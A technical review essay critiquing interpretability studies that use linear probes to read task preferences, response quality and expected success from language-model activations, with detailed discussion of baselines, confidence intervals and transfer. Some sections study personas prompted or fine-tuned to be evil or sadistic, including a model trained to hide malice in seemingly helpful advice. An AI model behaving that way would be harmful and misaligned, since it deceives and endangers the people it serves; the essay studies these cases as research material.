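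They also drew every scene in two styles, underwater and Western, and tested probes trained on one style with pictures in the other, which is the nearest equivalent of a left-out topic. The average correlation fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for the trained DINOv3 and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. The gap between trained and untrained networks on the new style was much smaller for CLIP, which learns from images with captions (0.34 against 0.31). In ResNet-50, an older design, the untrained network transferred better than the trained one. Part of what looks like generalisation can therefore come from the architecture and the input.

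A preference study could include the same control by fitting a probe to a copy of Gemma with random weights and testing it on left-out topics. Gilg and colleagues report neither this control nor a reverse score. A low reverse score would not discredit the probe, because a model that handles maths, fiction and legal questions has to represent much besides its preferences. The random-weight control would be more informative, since it would show how much of the 0.83 depends on Gemma's training.

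With the wrong ridge penalty, such a control can make the main probe look far better by comparison. When Kutluozen and colleagues used one fixed penalty, the random copy of DINOv3 explained 33% of the variance in the positions. When they chose the penalty separately for each network, the random copy explained 66%, while the trained network's result barely changed. Gilg and colleagues do not state how they set the penalty for their text encoder.

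### Fourteen topics

The published confidence intervals treat every task as independent, so they measure only how precisely the probe's score is known for the topics tested. Anyone using the probe on a new topic needs to know how much the score varies between topics.

Suppose a study computes one correlation for each of 14 topics, and the correlations have a standard deviation of 0.15. The 95% interval for their average is about ±0.09, compared with at most about ±0.02 for the published kind of interval. Adding tasks would hardly narrow the topic-based interval, because most of the uncertainty comes from which topics were included. A spread this large across topics would not be unusual. In Fomin's study, the loss of accuracy on a left-out dataset ranged from 1 to 25 percentage points.

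Judging generalisation by the average utility of each topic is just as uncertain. If a probe's average predictions for 14 topics had a correlation of 0.9 with the true averages, the 95% interval would run from 0.71 to 0.97.

For a pooled correlation, researchers can draw 14 topics at random with replacement, recompute the correlation from all the tasks in those topics, and repeat this thousands of times. Each topic will be missing from about 35% of the draws. Since harmful requests are at the bottom of Gemma's ranking, researchers could also use the draws without them to see how much the pooled correlation depends on that one topic.

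Fourteen topics give only a rough idea of how well a probe would do on the next one, but they are more useful for comparing two probes, because both face the same easy and difficult topics. If two probes were equally good, one of them would beat the other on 12 or more of the 14 topics only about 1.3% of the time. A count of the topics on which Gemma's probe beats the text encoder could therefore be convincing evidence that it is the better of the two.

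## Does the probe follow the model's preferences when the task stays the same?

Holding out a topic changes the tasks but not the model's preferences. A more direct way to separate preference from description is to keep the task's wording fixed and change what the model prefers. A maths problem about cheese is equally hard and equally harmless whether or not the model likes cheese, so a probe that detects only properties like difficulty and harmlessness should give it the same score in both cases. If the probe instead detects how much the model favours the task, the score should change with the model's choices.

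The simplest way to change a model's preferences is to put an instruction such as "You adore cheese" before the task. The researchers then apply the existing probe, without retraining it, at the end of the prompt, where attention may have brought in information from both the instruction and the task.

### Cheese, maths problems and biographies

For *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, Gilg picked eight subjects that were not training topics, including cheese, gardening and rainy weather. For each subject, he wrote a positive instruction, a negative instruction and six tasks. He then measured how much each instruction changed how often Gemma chose a task and how much it changed the probe's score for that task. The two changes had a correlation of 0.95 on targeted tasks (those about the instruction's subject) and 0.65 over all tasks. In the later paper, Gilg and colleagues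 again report about 0.95 on targeted tasks and say the result holds on both Gemma and Qwen.

The 0.95 is less impressive than it looks because it pools positive and negative instructions. Suppose the instructions raise or lower the rate at which Gemma chooses a targeted task by 30 percentage points on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points around each average. A probe that detected only whether the instruction was for or against the subject would then have a correlation of 30/√(30² + 10²), or 0.95. So the result shows that the probe's scores move in the right direction, but not that they predict which of two cheese tasks gains more.

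Gilg also repeated the full set of comparisons under each instruction and fitted new utilities. These had a correlation of only 0.11 with Gemma's default utilities, so a probe that just reproduced the default utilities would have a correlation of about 0.11 with the new ones. The probe's correlation was 0.63, and it predicted 66% of pairwise choices. Those results are well below the 0.86 and 77% it achieved without instructions, but its output clearly depends on the instructions.

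In a harder version, the instruction is about a task's subject, but the model also has preferences about the type of task. For example, Gemma reads "You hate cheese" and then a maths problem about cheese. On targeted tasks, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in behaviour at 0.86. Gilg also wrote 48 instructions in opposing pairs, where, for example, one instruction tells the model that it loves cheese and finds maths tedious, and the other that it loves maths and finds cheese boring. The correlation for these was 0.88. Both instructions in a pair contain similar amounts of praise and complaint about the same two things, so the prompt's overall tone cannot explain why the scores differ, and the activations must contain information about which thing is being praised.

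The subtlest version uses ten-sentence biographies that differ in a single sentence, such as "You are fascinated by TED talks on AI" or "You find TED talks on AI painfully dull". Gemma was tested on 40 comparisons, covering 20 interests for each of two base characters. In each comparison, the probe ranked 50 tasks, one of which matched the edited sentence. It ranked the matching task first in 36 comparisons and second, behind a similar task, in the other four. Random guessing would put it first less than once in 40 attempts on average. On Qwen, the probe succeeded in 26 of 28 comparisons, and both misses involved the same maths problem.

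Across all the tasks in these comparisons, however, changes in the probe's score correlated with changes in behaviour at only 0.62 on Gemma and 0.63 on Qwen. The probe identifies the task an edit targets much better than it predicts the edit's effect on the other tasks.

### What the added text could explain

Gilg and colleagues argue that a descriptive probe should not respond to an edit to one sentence out of ten. This is too strong, because the edit changes the input even when the task stays the same, and a probe could be describing the edited sentence. Suppose Gemma has a feature for "the prompt describes the subject of this request favourably". The feature would pass all three tests, since it responds to who is said to love what, but it would only describe the prompt.

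A suitable control would be a probe on a text encoder that reads the instruction together with the task. If that probe also ranked the right task first in most of the biographies, the result would be weak evidence of valuation. Gilg and colleagues report this control for some of the persona experiments below, but not for the cheese instructions or the biographies.

A reader of the early report suggested that the probe might detect what the model is likely to write about next, since a model that chooses between two tasks goes on to write about the one it chose. Gilg replied that the probe is applied to one task at a time, with no alternative to choose from. This answer works well for harmless tasks. If the only request is for a cheese recipe, the response will be about cheese whether the model loves or hates cheese, so a detector of the next subject would not distinguish the two instructions.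 The answer is less convincing for harmful requests, because the model may refuse, and so what it writes next depends on its attitude to the task.

### Transfer to other characters

A persona prompt changes many preferences at once. Gilg and colleagues measured Gemma's choices under 15 such prompts and selected six characters whose preferences differed from one another: a mathematician, a strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI called Aura that believes it has subjective experience, and an evil character called Damien Kross who enjoys cruelty. They trained a probe on the preferences of the Assistant, which has no persona prompt. They then applied the probe to activations recorded under each persona prompt and compared its predictions with that persona's utilities.

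The result needs a baseline because a mathematician and a helpful assistant dislike some of the same tasks. If a probe ignored the persona prompt and predicted the Assistant's utilities perfectly, its correlation with the persona's utilities would equal the correlation between the two sets of utilities. Gilg and colleagues use that correlation as the baseline, and the probe beats it for all six personas. For the evil persona, which tends to like what the Assistant dislikes, the baseline is −0.146 and the probe reaches +0.243. Probes trained on the other personas also beat their baselines in all 42 combinations of training and test persona, with an average correlation of about 0.44.

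Beating the baseline shows that the probe's scores change with the persona, but they need not change to match its preferences. Suppose that two independent properties, appeal and harm, vary by the same amount across tasks, and that

Assistant's utility = appeal − harm

evil persona's utility = 0.75 × appeal + harm

These utilities have a correlation of −0.14. Suppose the evil prompt only weakens the probe's response to harm, so that its score becomes appeal − 0.4 × harm. The score still falls as harm increases, even though the evil persona prefers harmful tasks. Yet its correlation with the evil persona's utilities is +0.26, because appeal, which both characters value, now has more influence on the score. A probe that had only become less sensitive to harm could therefore produce numbers very close to the real ones.

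This explanation is plausible because the researchers read the activations at the end of the user's message, where, in a separate test described below, the evil prompt narrowed the probe's gap between harmful and harmless requests but did not reverse it. They could check it directly by computing the correlation among harmful tasks alone, where a weaker response to harm cannot help the probe.

When Gemma plays a different persona, the probes' scores shift only partly towards that persona's preferences and keep a strong bias towards the persona they were trained on. In the test for a general goodness score, their predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the utilities of the persona Gemma was playing, compared with 0.67 with those of the training persona. Training on several personas improves predictions for new ones. With 2,000 training tasks in total, the average correlation on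 a new persona was 0.49 after training on one persona and 0.71 after training on four.

### Why the evil persona's result changed sign

The early report tested the same Damien Kross character, under the name "sadist", and found a correlation of −0.16 between the Assistant's probe and the sadist's utilities. The comparable figure in the paper is +0.243. The paper's similar-looking figure of −0.146 is the baseline that the probe has to beat.

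Chance differences between tasks cannot explain the change. If −0.16 comes from 2,500 tasks and +0.243 from 1,000, their 95% confidence intervals are about −0.20 to −0.12 and 0.18 to 0.30. Neither text accounts for the difference, but several parts of the method changed:

| | Early report | Paper |
|---|---|---|
| Layer | 31 | 32 |
| Token | Start of the model's turn | End of the user's turn |
| Tasks used to train the probe | 10,000 | 4,000 |
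| Tasks used to measure the persona's utilities | 2,500 | 6,000 |

The layer is an unlikely cause. Gilg and colleagues found that average transfer between personas stayed roughly constant from layer 25 to layer 53, although an average over 42 combinations could hide a change in one of them. The token is a more likely cause. The tokens around the end of the user's turn give nearly equal scores for the Assistant, but an evil prompt might affect them differently. Changing one item at a time would settle the question with little work. Until someone does this, the positive correlation for the evil persona is fragile.

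In a smaller experiment for the early report, a probe trained on a villain persona predicted the sadist's utilities with a correlation of 0.68. Gemma's activations therefore contain information about the sadist's preferences that a linear probe can detect, but the probe trained on the Assistant persona detects little of it.

### Harmful tasks that score higher

The paper's most striking evidence comes from the 500 matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests used to compare the preference vector with the text encoder. Gilg and colleagues prefilled Gemma's answer to every request, which means they inserted an answer that fulfilled the request as though Gemma had written it. They read the probe at the token that closes this answer and subtracted the harmless score from the harmful one. They also scored the same conversations with the text encoder's probe.

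| Probe | Gap under the Assistant | Gap under the evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| Text encoder | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Under the evil prompt, Gemma's probe scores the harmful version higher, so harm does not always lower its score. The encoder's probe still scores the harmful version lower. The Aura prompt shrinks the gap in Gemma's probe without reversing it, so not every persona prompt causes the reversal.

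The difference between the probe and the encoder is partly one of degree. The encoder's gap also shrinks by about two thirds, and the reversed gap in Gemma's probe is only a quarter as large as the original. The gap also clearly reverses in only one of the four settings Gilg and colleagues tried. In the other three (at the end of the user's message on both models, and after a prefilled answer on Qwen), the gap narrows but harmful requests still score lower.

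The failure at the end of the user's message matters most for predicting what a model will do, because by the end of a prefilled answer the task is already finished. The probe may fail at the end of the user's message because the evil prompt alone does not fully put Gemma into character. When the researchers gave Gemma this prompt and asked what makes a meaningful life, it refused to play the role and praised empathy. A prefilled harmful answer may push it into the role. If so, the reversal depends on the text of the answer as well as the prompt, and the probe's earlier reading may be correct because Gemma is still mostly the Assistant at that point.

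Results for truth and politics are similarly mixed. A prompt that makes Gemma a compulsive liar changes the separation between true and false statements from a Cohen's d of +1.9 to −1.84, measured at the end of the user's message. The effects on Qwen are smaller. For political statements, Qwen's probe clearly reverses when the prompt switches between a Democrat and a Republican persona, while Gemma's probe shows a large gap for the Democrat and almost none for the Republican.

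The encoder's probe also reverses its scores for true and false statements when the prompt instructs the model to lie, so a reversal is possible without access to the activations of the model making the choices. Gilg and colleagues use this result to show that their baseline is not weak, which makes the failure to reverse on harm more informative. But the same result also weakens the truth result as evidence of valuation.

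Even within a single model, a direction that does not represent preference can reverse. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, studied directions that separate factual from non-factual information. Information represented as factual at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end, and vice versa. The changes mainly affected information relevant to the conversation, while the representation of general information mostly stayed the same. Since factuality is normally a descriptive property, one cannot assume that only evaluative directions change with context.

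The evidence that the probe tracks preference is stronger where its scores match the model's choices in detail, as they do for the opposing instructions about cheese and maths. The findings of Lampinen and colleagues also make it unclear whether the probe would still track preferences after twenty turns of conversation, because Gilg and colleagues test only single prompts with at most one prefilled answer.

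### Preference or compliance with the prompt

The probe might instead track how well a task fits the persona prompt. The evil prompt calls for threats and sabotage, so a harmful answer complies with it. The slacker prompt explicitly describes the short, easy tasks the character wants. Because each of the six prompts describes its character's tastes, a signal for fit with the prompt would match the persona's preferences in nearly every case.

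Gilg and colleagues raise this objection and answer it mainly with a steering result. Adding the preference vector to the activations can make Gemma choose a task that goes against its persona prompt. This rules out the possibility that the vector simply makes the model more obedient, but the vector could still mark each task as fitting the prompt. In that case, adding it to an unsuitable task might lead Gemma to treat the task as suitable and choose it.

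The Assistant provides better evidence against the objection. It has no persona prompt to comply with, but the probe predicts its choices best of all, and steering along the same direction changes how willing it is to do a task. So the probe cannot depend on a persona prompt. A broader objection remains, that the probe measures how well a task fits whatever role the model is playing, including the role its developers trained into it. When a character's tastes come entirely from a description, it is hard to distinguish the tasks that fit the role from the tasks the character prefers.

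Choices that depart from the prompt can help show whether the probe follows the model's preferences or only its compliance with the prompt. Researchers could have another model rate how well each task suits the persona's description, then compute the partial correlation between the probe's scores and the persona's utilities, controlling for those ratings. If the probe still predicted choices that don't fit the description, compliance would be a poor explanation for its scores. Gemma sometimes refuses to play the evil character, which suggests that such choices exist.

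### Characters trained into the weights

Training a character into the weights avoids the problem of added text, because the prompt can stay the same before and after training. A text encoder would give identical scores in both cases, and the model has no persona prompt to comply with.

Gilg and colleagues used versions of Llama-3.1-8B that Maiya and colleagues had fine-tuned to be sarcastic, poetic or loving, for example. Another version had learned to hide malice in seemingly helpful advice. The researchers measured each version's utilities on 1,000 tasks and applied a probe trained on the original model. The probe beat the baseline on all 11 versions. The gain was largest for the malicious version, whose utilities had a correlation of −0.14 with the original model's utilities and 0.25 with the probe's predictions. These figures are close to those for the evil persona on Gemma, and a weaker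 response to harm could explain both results.

The result of 11 out of 11 uses the best of five layers for each character. If the five layers were equally good, picking the highest score would add only about 0.03 by chance. That is far too little to explain the malicious version's result, but it could matter for characters whose scores are close to the baseline. Gilg wrote in a comment on the early report that transfer to these fine-tuned characters worked less well the more they differed from the Assistant.

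The other experiment of this kind had a much weaker result. Gilg and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-3.5-122B on 1,485 examples to make it a sadist. The fine-tuned model picked the harmful task in 78% of choices and rarely refused, and its general abilities were almost unchanged. A probe trained on the sadist's own preferences had a correlation of 0.71. The correlation was only −0.10 when the default model's probe was applied to the sadist, and +0.05 when the sadist's probe was applied to the default model. Gilg and colleagues call this a clear negative result and contrast it with the correlations of 0.4 to 0.7 typical of prompted personas.

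By the paper's own standard, though, these scores need to be compared with a baseline, the correlation between the two characters' utilities, which the paper does not report. It may well be strongly negative, because the sadist ranks harmful requests near the top and maths at the bottom. If it were −0.5, a score of −0.10 would be 0.40 above it, about the same margin as for the evil persona on Gemma. The low scores would still make the probe useless for predicting what the sadist prefers, but they would not show that the two characters share less than Gemma's personas do.

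The paper's abstract originally described preference representations as "largely shared" across personas. It now says only that "some preference information transfers" across the prompted personas tested. The narrower wording fits the evidence better, especially for characters that differ sharply from the Assistant.

The cause of the poor transfer on Qwen is also unclear. The experiment differed from most of the work on Gemma in the model, the character and the method of creating the character. The researchers also kept the sadist prompt in place when they read the fine-tuned model's activations, so the test does not isolate the effect of the weights. Testing the default probe on the original Qwen model with the same prompt would help separate the two. If the probe failed there too, fine-tuning would not be the main cause. If it worked, the new weights would be the likely cause, and a probe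 tested only on prompted characters could miss a change in preferences that came from further training.

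## Do probes for response quality and expected reward carry over to new subjects?

Probes for reward signals predict ratings or success instead of the model's own choices. They may also fail on new subjects, but the shortcuts they could learn are different.

Recognising the topic helps a response-quality probe much less than a task-preference probe. Preference datasets usually contain two responses to the same prompt, one of which a rater has marked as better. Both responses share a topic, so a probe that gave every maths response the same score could not rank them. The greater risk comes from properties, such as length, that differ between the two responses and that raters reward whatever the subject. A probe that detects only length could do as well on a new subject as on a familiar one.

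### Reading a verdict from the model

Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, extracted judgements from 15 models with between 0.5 and 123 billion parameters. They show a model two texts and ask, for example, which summary is more coherent. They then fill in the answer twice, once ending in "1" and once in "2", and record the activations x₁ and x₂ at that final number. After subtracting the average activation for each ending, which removes the difference between the digits themselves, they fit

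P(1 is the better choice) = σ(w·(x₁ − x₂))

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Whatever the two prompts have in common, including the subject of the texts, cancels out in the subtraction.

They also tried an unsupervised probe, which finds w without labels by taking the direction along which the differences x₁ − x₂ vary most. The sign of this direction is arbitrary, so users still need some way to tell which end means "better".

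The main results come from random splits, with half of each dataset for training and half for testing. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot answers that people compared in pairs, both kinds of probe reached an F1 score of about 0.8. (F1 combines how many of a classifier's positive predictions are right with how many of the true positives it finds. Guessing gives about 0.5 if both answers are equally common.)

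Maiya and colleagues then trained probes for Llama 3.1 70B on each of six datasets and tested them on the other five. Three datasets contain human ratings of news summaries or short stories. The other three test common sense, such as which ending fits a story, and have definite right answers. Averaging the published scores over the five training datasets gives:

| Test dataset | What the labels record | F1, supervised | F1, unsupervised |
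|---|---|---|---|
| NEWSROOM | Ratings of news summaries | 0.70 | 0.77 |
| SummEval | Ratings of news summaries | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| HANNA | Ratings of short stories | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| ROCStories | The right story ending | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| MCTACO | Common sense about time | 0.77 | 0.95 |
| CaTeRS | Causes and order of events | 0.71 | 0.78 |

The choice of training dataset hardly affected the unsupervised probes. Their scores on any given test dataset differed by at most 0.01. Most pairs of probe directions had an absolute cosine similarity above 0.7, so the probes had apparently all learned much the same feature.

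That may be a signal for whether the filled-in answer agrees with the model's own judgement, much like the assent that Lu and colleagues found in their valence-assent axis. If so, the model does the subject-specific work, judging coherence in one dataset and plausible endings in another, and the probe then only has to detect whether the filled-in "1" or "2" matches that judgement. Such a probe would be useful on many subjects, but its success would not show that the model has one standard of quality for all of them.

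Supervised probes did not generalise better when their training data covered similar subject matter. A probe trained on NEWSROOM scored 0.66 on SummEval, although both contain news summaries, while one trained on ROCStories scored 0.77. Across the three rating datasets, probes trained on another rating dataset averaged 0.64, and those trained on ROCStories or MCTACO averaged 0.75. Maiya and colleagues suggest that training with labels makes a probe pick up details of its own task. Label noise may also contribute, since people disagree more about coherence than about which story ending makes sense.

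### Tests within one dataset

In *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, Galatolo and Beloucif (2026) use probes to reduce human labelling. They fit a probe to 500 labelled pairs, use it to label up to 50,000 more pairs from the same dataset, and fine-tune a model on the result. The probe scores each response from the activation at its last token, and the higher-scoring response in each pair is labelled "chosen".

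The probe labels only the dataset it learned from, so these results come from random splits. For Qwen 3 0.6B, a very small model, the probe agreed with the original labels on 57.7% of pairs in HH-RLHF, 62.1% in UltraFeedback and 75.3% in Nectar. The HH-RLHF labels are human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, while those in UltraFeedback and Nectar come from GPT-4. When Galatolo and Beloucif asked the same model to judge the pairs in words, it performed at chance on all three datasets, so its activations contain information that is missing from its answers.

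Two annotators of HH-RLHF agree only about 63% of the time, and Galatolo and Beloucif treat this as a ceiling that their probe approaches. The ceiling could be higher. Suppose that on every pair, each annotator independently gives the majority's answer with probability p. They agree if both give it or neither does, so

p² + (1 − p)² = 0.63

and p is about 0.755. A probe that always predicted the majority's answer would then match a single annotator about 75% of the time. The ceiling would be as low as 63% only if people agreed completely on some pairs and split evenly on all the others. A score of 57.7% may therefore be well short of what is possible.

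Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, also train probes on UltraFeedback. They fine-tune three models of 3 to 4 billion parameters with each of six algorithms that train models to favour preferred responses. For every version, they subtract the activation at the end of the rejected response from the activation at the end of the chosen one. They then fit a logistic regression to distinguish these differences (labelled 1) from their negatives (labelled 0). The probe classifies a difference and its negative either both correctly or both incorrectly, so including both adds no independent evidence.

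Two of the algorithms, KTO and GRPO, made the chosen and rejected responses easier to separate. DPO and ORPO made this harder in the Llama and Qwen models. The ORPO result may partly reflect general damage to the model, since Llama's average score on MT-Bench fell from 6.33 to 2.12. DPO raised the same model's score slightly, to 6.45, so a model's answers can improve even when its preferences become harder to detect with a linear probe.

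Sinha and colleagues use UltraFeedback for both the fine-tuning and the probes, so their results do not show whether a quality probe works on other datasets. If the fine-tuning included the pairs on which they tested the probe, the separation could also reflect memorised labels. A test on another preference dataset would address both problems.

Changing the raters can matter as much as changing the subject. Galatolo and Beloucif examined PRISM, a dataset of preferences from people with diverse cultural backgrounds, and grouped its conversations by the raters' location and age. The averages for chosen and rejected responses were clearly separated in the pre-trained model, but the gap was much smaller or absent in the standard fine-tuned model. A quality probe that works on new subjects may therefore fail for a new group of raters.

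*What Do Llamas Really Think?* (2023) trained a probe on harmless comparisons and applied it to controversial ones, which have no true labels, so nobody can check whether the probe transferred. Testing such a probe on whole categories of harmless comparisons left out of its training would show how well it works on new subjects. But it could still behave differently on controversial comparisons, for example if the model has learned to avoid taking sides.

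### How length and style carry a probe across subjects

If raters prefer the longer response in 65% of pairs in every subject, a probe that detects only length will be 65% accurate on each subject, including any that researchers leave out of training. Its accuracy will not drop on the new subjects, which would normally count as evidence that it generalises well.

Researchers can detect this by scoring the probe separately on pairs in which raters preferred the longer response and pairs in which they preferred the shorter one:

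| Pairs | Share of all pairs | Probe that detects only length | Probe that detects quality, equally well at any length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters preferred the longer response | 65% | 100% | 65% |
| Raters preferred the shorter response | 35% | 0% | 65% |
| All pairs | 100% | 65% | 65% |

Both probes have the same overall accuracy, but only the one that detects quality beats chance when the better response is shorter. A real probe probably falls between the two. Even a mild bias toward longer responses could fully explain scores as low as 57.7% or 62.1%, so the accuracy of always picking the longer response is an essential baseline.

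Response length can affect a probe in two ways. When the probe reads the last token of a response, attention may have gathered information there about how much text came before. This cannot happen directly in the method of Maiya and colleagues, because both of their prompts contain both texts, and the subtraction removes what the prompts share. But length can still affect their method if the model rates longer texts as better, because a probe that reads the model's rating will then favour them too.

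The same is true of style, since raters may favour neat lists, a confident tone or a polite opening in answers about law as much as in answers about cooking. A second dataset helps only if its raters have different preferences, and two datasets labelled by GPT-4 may well reflect the same stylistic preferences. A more informative test would be to rewrite each response in another style or at another length without changing its content, and measure how much the score changes.

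The nearest existing test uses LLMBar, a collection of paired responses for checking whether a judge can tell which one follows the instruction. Several of its subsets are designed to mislead language-model judges. Maiya and colleagues trained probes on the ordinary subsets and applied them to the misleading ones. Accuracy fell both for the probes and for the choices Llama 3.1 70B itself gave when asked directly, but it fell less for the probes on all but one subset.

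### Predicting success before the answer

Correctness has an advantage over ratings, because long or well-phrased answers do not earn extra credit. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) test whether activations at the end of a question predict if the model will answer it correctly, using six models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Their probe is simpler than a regression, since its direction is the average activation for questions the model gets right minus the average for those it gets wrong.

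They train the probe on TriviaQA, a large set of trivia questions, and choose the layer using a separate set of 10,000 trivia questions. They then test it on five other datasets, none of which influenced these choices. Their baseline is a logistic regression on text embeddings from OpenAI. The scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a probe ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, and guessing gives 0.5. The averages here are over the six models:

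| Test questions | Probe on activations (range) | Text-encoder baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia, familiar | 0.78 (0.73–0.83) | 0.81 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.75 (0.68–0.83) | 0.66 |
| Countries of cities | 0.84 (0.73–0.88) | 0.68 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.66 (0.59–0.77) | 0.61 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.83 (0.78–0.86) | 0.44 |
| GSM8K, school maths word problems | 0.56 (0.50–0.60) | 0.57 |

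On trivia, the text encoder does slightly better on average than the activation probe, but its scores fall sharply on new datasets. The probe does well on cities, birth years and simple arithmetic, moderately on medals, and little better than chance on word problems. For Qwen 2.5 7B, however, the text encoder beats the probe on medals, by 0.622 to 0.586. For Llama 3.3 70B, asking the model how confident it is works better than the probe on simple arithmetic, with an AUC of 0.913 compared with 0.835.

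AUC measures only how well a probe ranks questions, but deciding which answers to distrust also requires a cut-off. On cities, the trivia probe for Ministral 8B has an AUC of 0.840, but its accuracy is 50% with a cut-off from the trivia data. Training on cities instead gives 77%. The trivia probe evidently ranks the city questions well but scores nearly all of them on the same side of the cut-off. A few labelled examples from the new subject could correct this.

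The results also depend on the probe's training data. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues trained probes on each of the other datasets and found that the probes' directions were mostly close to perpendicular. Some transferred well, but the trivia probe transferred best overall. The researchers suggest that this is because trivia covers many subjects, so a probe trained on it has fewer dataset-specific cues to pick up.

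### Why trivia does not carry over to word problems

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that factual recall and mathematical reasoning may involve different internal signals. One supporting result is that probes trained on GSM8K were 65% to 67% accurate on its word problems, while probes trained on trivia were 50% accurate. The activations therefore contain some information about success on word problems that the trivia direction doesn't capture. The same direction works well for sums such as 5 plus 2, so the difficulty is not with arithmetic in general.

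The choice of layer explains part of the failure. At the layer that works best for GSM8K, the AUC rises from 0.499 to 0.625 for Llama 3.3 70B and from 0.602 to 0.678 for Qwen 2.5 7B. These scores are somewhat optimistic because the layer was chosen using the test data, but they suggest that the best layer may differ between trivia and word problems.

The way the models answered may also matter. They solved only 11% to 44% of the GSM8K problems, whereas a Llama model with only 8 billion parameters solved about 91% in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou, 2026). The low scores suggest that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' models mostly answered without writing out their working. A probe might be better or worse at predicting whether a model can solve a word problem step by step than whether it can solve one without written working.

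Earlier work had similar results. According to Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues, Anthropic researchers fine-tuned models in 2022 to predict whether they would answer a question correctly, and the models predicted this reasonably well but struggled on new kinds of task.

### Difficulty and fame

A probe for expected success may measure how hard a question is for models in general, rather than whether this particular model can answer it. The two are difficult to separate because hard questions are, by definition, the ones that models tend to get wrong.

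Much of the difficulty of factual questions comes from how obscure the subject is. Among the people whose birth years Mistral 7B gets right, the highest-scoring include Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, while the British actor Jim Carter is near the bottom. A signal for fame would help with people, cities and trivia, since models are trained on more text about famous subjects. It would be useless for the math word problems in GSM8K, so it could explain both the failure there and the successes elsewhere.

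Some models answered "I don't know" to certain questions, and these questions scored lowest, below those the models answered incorrectly. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues interpret the direction as a measure of confidence. This fits the data, but models may also be most likely to say "I don't know" about obscure people, in which case a direction that tracks fame would produce the same pattern.

The text-encoder baseline is only a partial control. It shows that OpenAI's embeddings don't provide a measure of difficulty that carries over from trivia, but the model's own activations might provide a better one. Six models answered the same questions, so a stronger control would count how many of the other five models got each question right and test the probe only among questions with the same count. If the probe still separated the model's successes from its failures, general difficulty could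 not be the whole explanation.

### Learning expected reward from unfinished solutions

Xu and colleagues train a probe to predict success throughout a solution as well as at the start. Their target is the value of a state, a term from reinforcement learning. Here it means the chance that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from the text so far. The probe is a small two-layer neural network, not a linear probe. They train it by temporal-difference learning:

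1. Let the model solve a set of problems, and give each solution a reward of 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if not.
2. Record the activations at one layer after every token.
3. Feed each recorded vector to the probe, which outputs a predicted value.
4. Compare each prediction with the one that follows it, and the last prediction with the reward.
5. Adjust the probe to make the squared differences smaller.

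The difference in step 4 is the temporal-difference error:

δt = γV(st) − V(st−1), and at the end δ = r − V(sT)

where V(st) is the prediction after t tokens, T is the length of the solution, r is the reward, and γ is a discount just below 1. Take a short solution with predictions of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9. If the answer is correct, the errors are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. If it is wrong, the last error is −0.9, so training mainly pulls down the final prediction, and over many rounds the correction spreads back to earlier ones.

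Minimising all the squared errors together can train a probe to predict the wrong values. Suppose a model finds the key step in half of its attempts and then always succeeds, but otherwise always fails. The correct values are 0.5 at the start, 1 after finding the step and 0 after missing it. The probe would predict 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, because squaring penalises one large jump more than two smaller ones with the same total. Temporal-difference learning usually avoids this by treating the later prediction as fixed during each adjustment. The AUC would not change in this example, because the values stay in the same order.

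A simpler method, direct regression, trains every prediction on the final reward. Xu and colleagues prefer temporal-difference learning because it makes the predictions consistent from step to step, whereas direct regression can rely on fixed properties of the question, such as its difficulty.

This argument is plausible for the middle of a solution but weak for the start, where most of the testing takes place. Before the model has written anything, the probe can only use the question. With a discount close to 1, both methods should also train the probe to predict nearly the same value at that point, which is the share of attempts at the question that succeed. Properties of the question that predict success will therefore help the probe under either method.

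The baselines support this concern. Across four models and two benchmarks, MATH500 (competition maths) and ARC (science questions), the value probe had an average AUC of 0.67, compared with 0.62 for question length alone. For the smallest model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, question length beat the probe on both benchmarks, by 0.77 to 0.71 and 0.65 to 0.63. Xu and colleagues also tried a version of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues' probe, which averaged 0.60. That comparison cannot show that temporal-difference learning is better than direct regression, because the two probes also differ in form.

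### What transfers in the value probe

The main scores come from a random split of each benchmark, with 80% used for training. Xu and colleagues report one transfer test of the value probe's predictions. They trained the probe on MATH500 using Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and applied it to GSM8K, where its AUC was 0.692, about the same as its 0.69 on MATH500. Both datasets consist of maths problems, so this tests transfer to a new difficulty level and style more than to a new subject.

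Question length reached an AUC of 0.661 on GSM8K, only 0.03 below the probe. If the test used the standard 1,319 problems and the model got about 9% wrong, there would be about 120 failures and the standard error of the AUC would be roughly 0.02. A gap of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

A related probe predicts changes in value from one paragraph to the next. Xu and colleagues trained it on MATH500, then used it on GSM8K to choose among four candidate continuations at each step. Accuracy was 94.4%, compared with 90.7% when they picked continuations at random, a reduction in errors of about 40%. This is a more practical sign of transfer than a small difference in AUC, though again only within maths.

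Most of what Xu and colleagues call transfer concerns which entries of the activation vector carry the information. They rank the entries by the size of the probe's weights and find that the top 1%, which they call value neurons, predict success almost as well as the whole vector. To compare two sets, they divide the number of neurons that appear in both by the number that appear in at least one. For the top 1% in Qwen-2.5-7B and in two versions with further training, this ratio was between 0.24 and 0.29, compared with 0.005 for random sets. A ratio of 0.28 means that each set shares about 44% of its neurons with the other. Sets from different datasets also overlapped more than expected by chance.

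These comparisons fit a new probe for every dataset and model. Two probes can use the same neurons with different weights, so the overlap does not show that either could replace the other. Xu and colleagues also caution that some neurons may have been selected because their activations are large. However, a probe they trained to predict the next token selected almost entirely different neurons.

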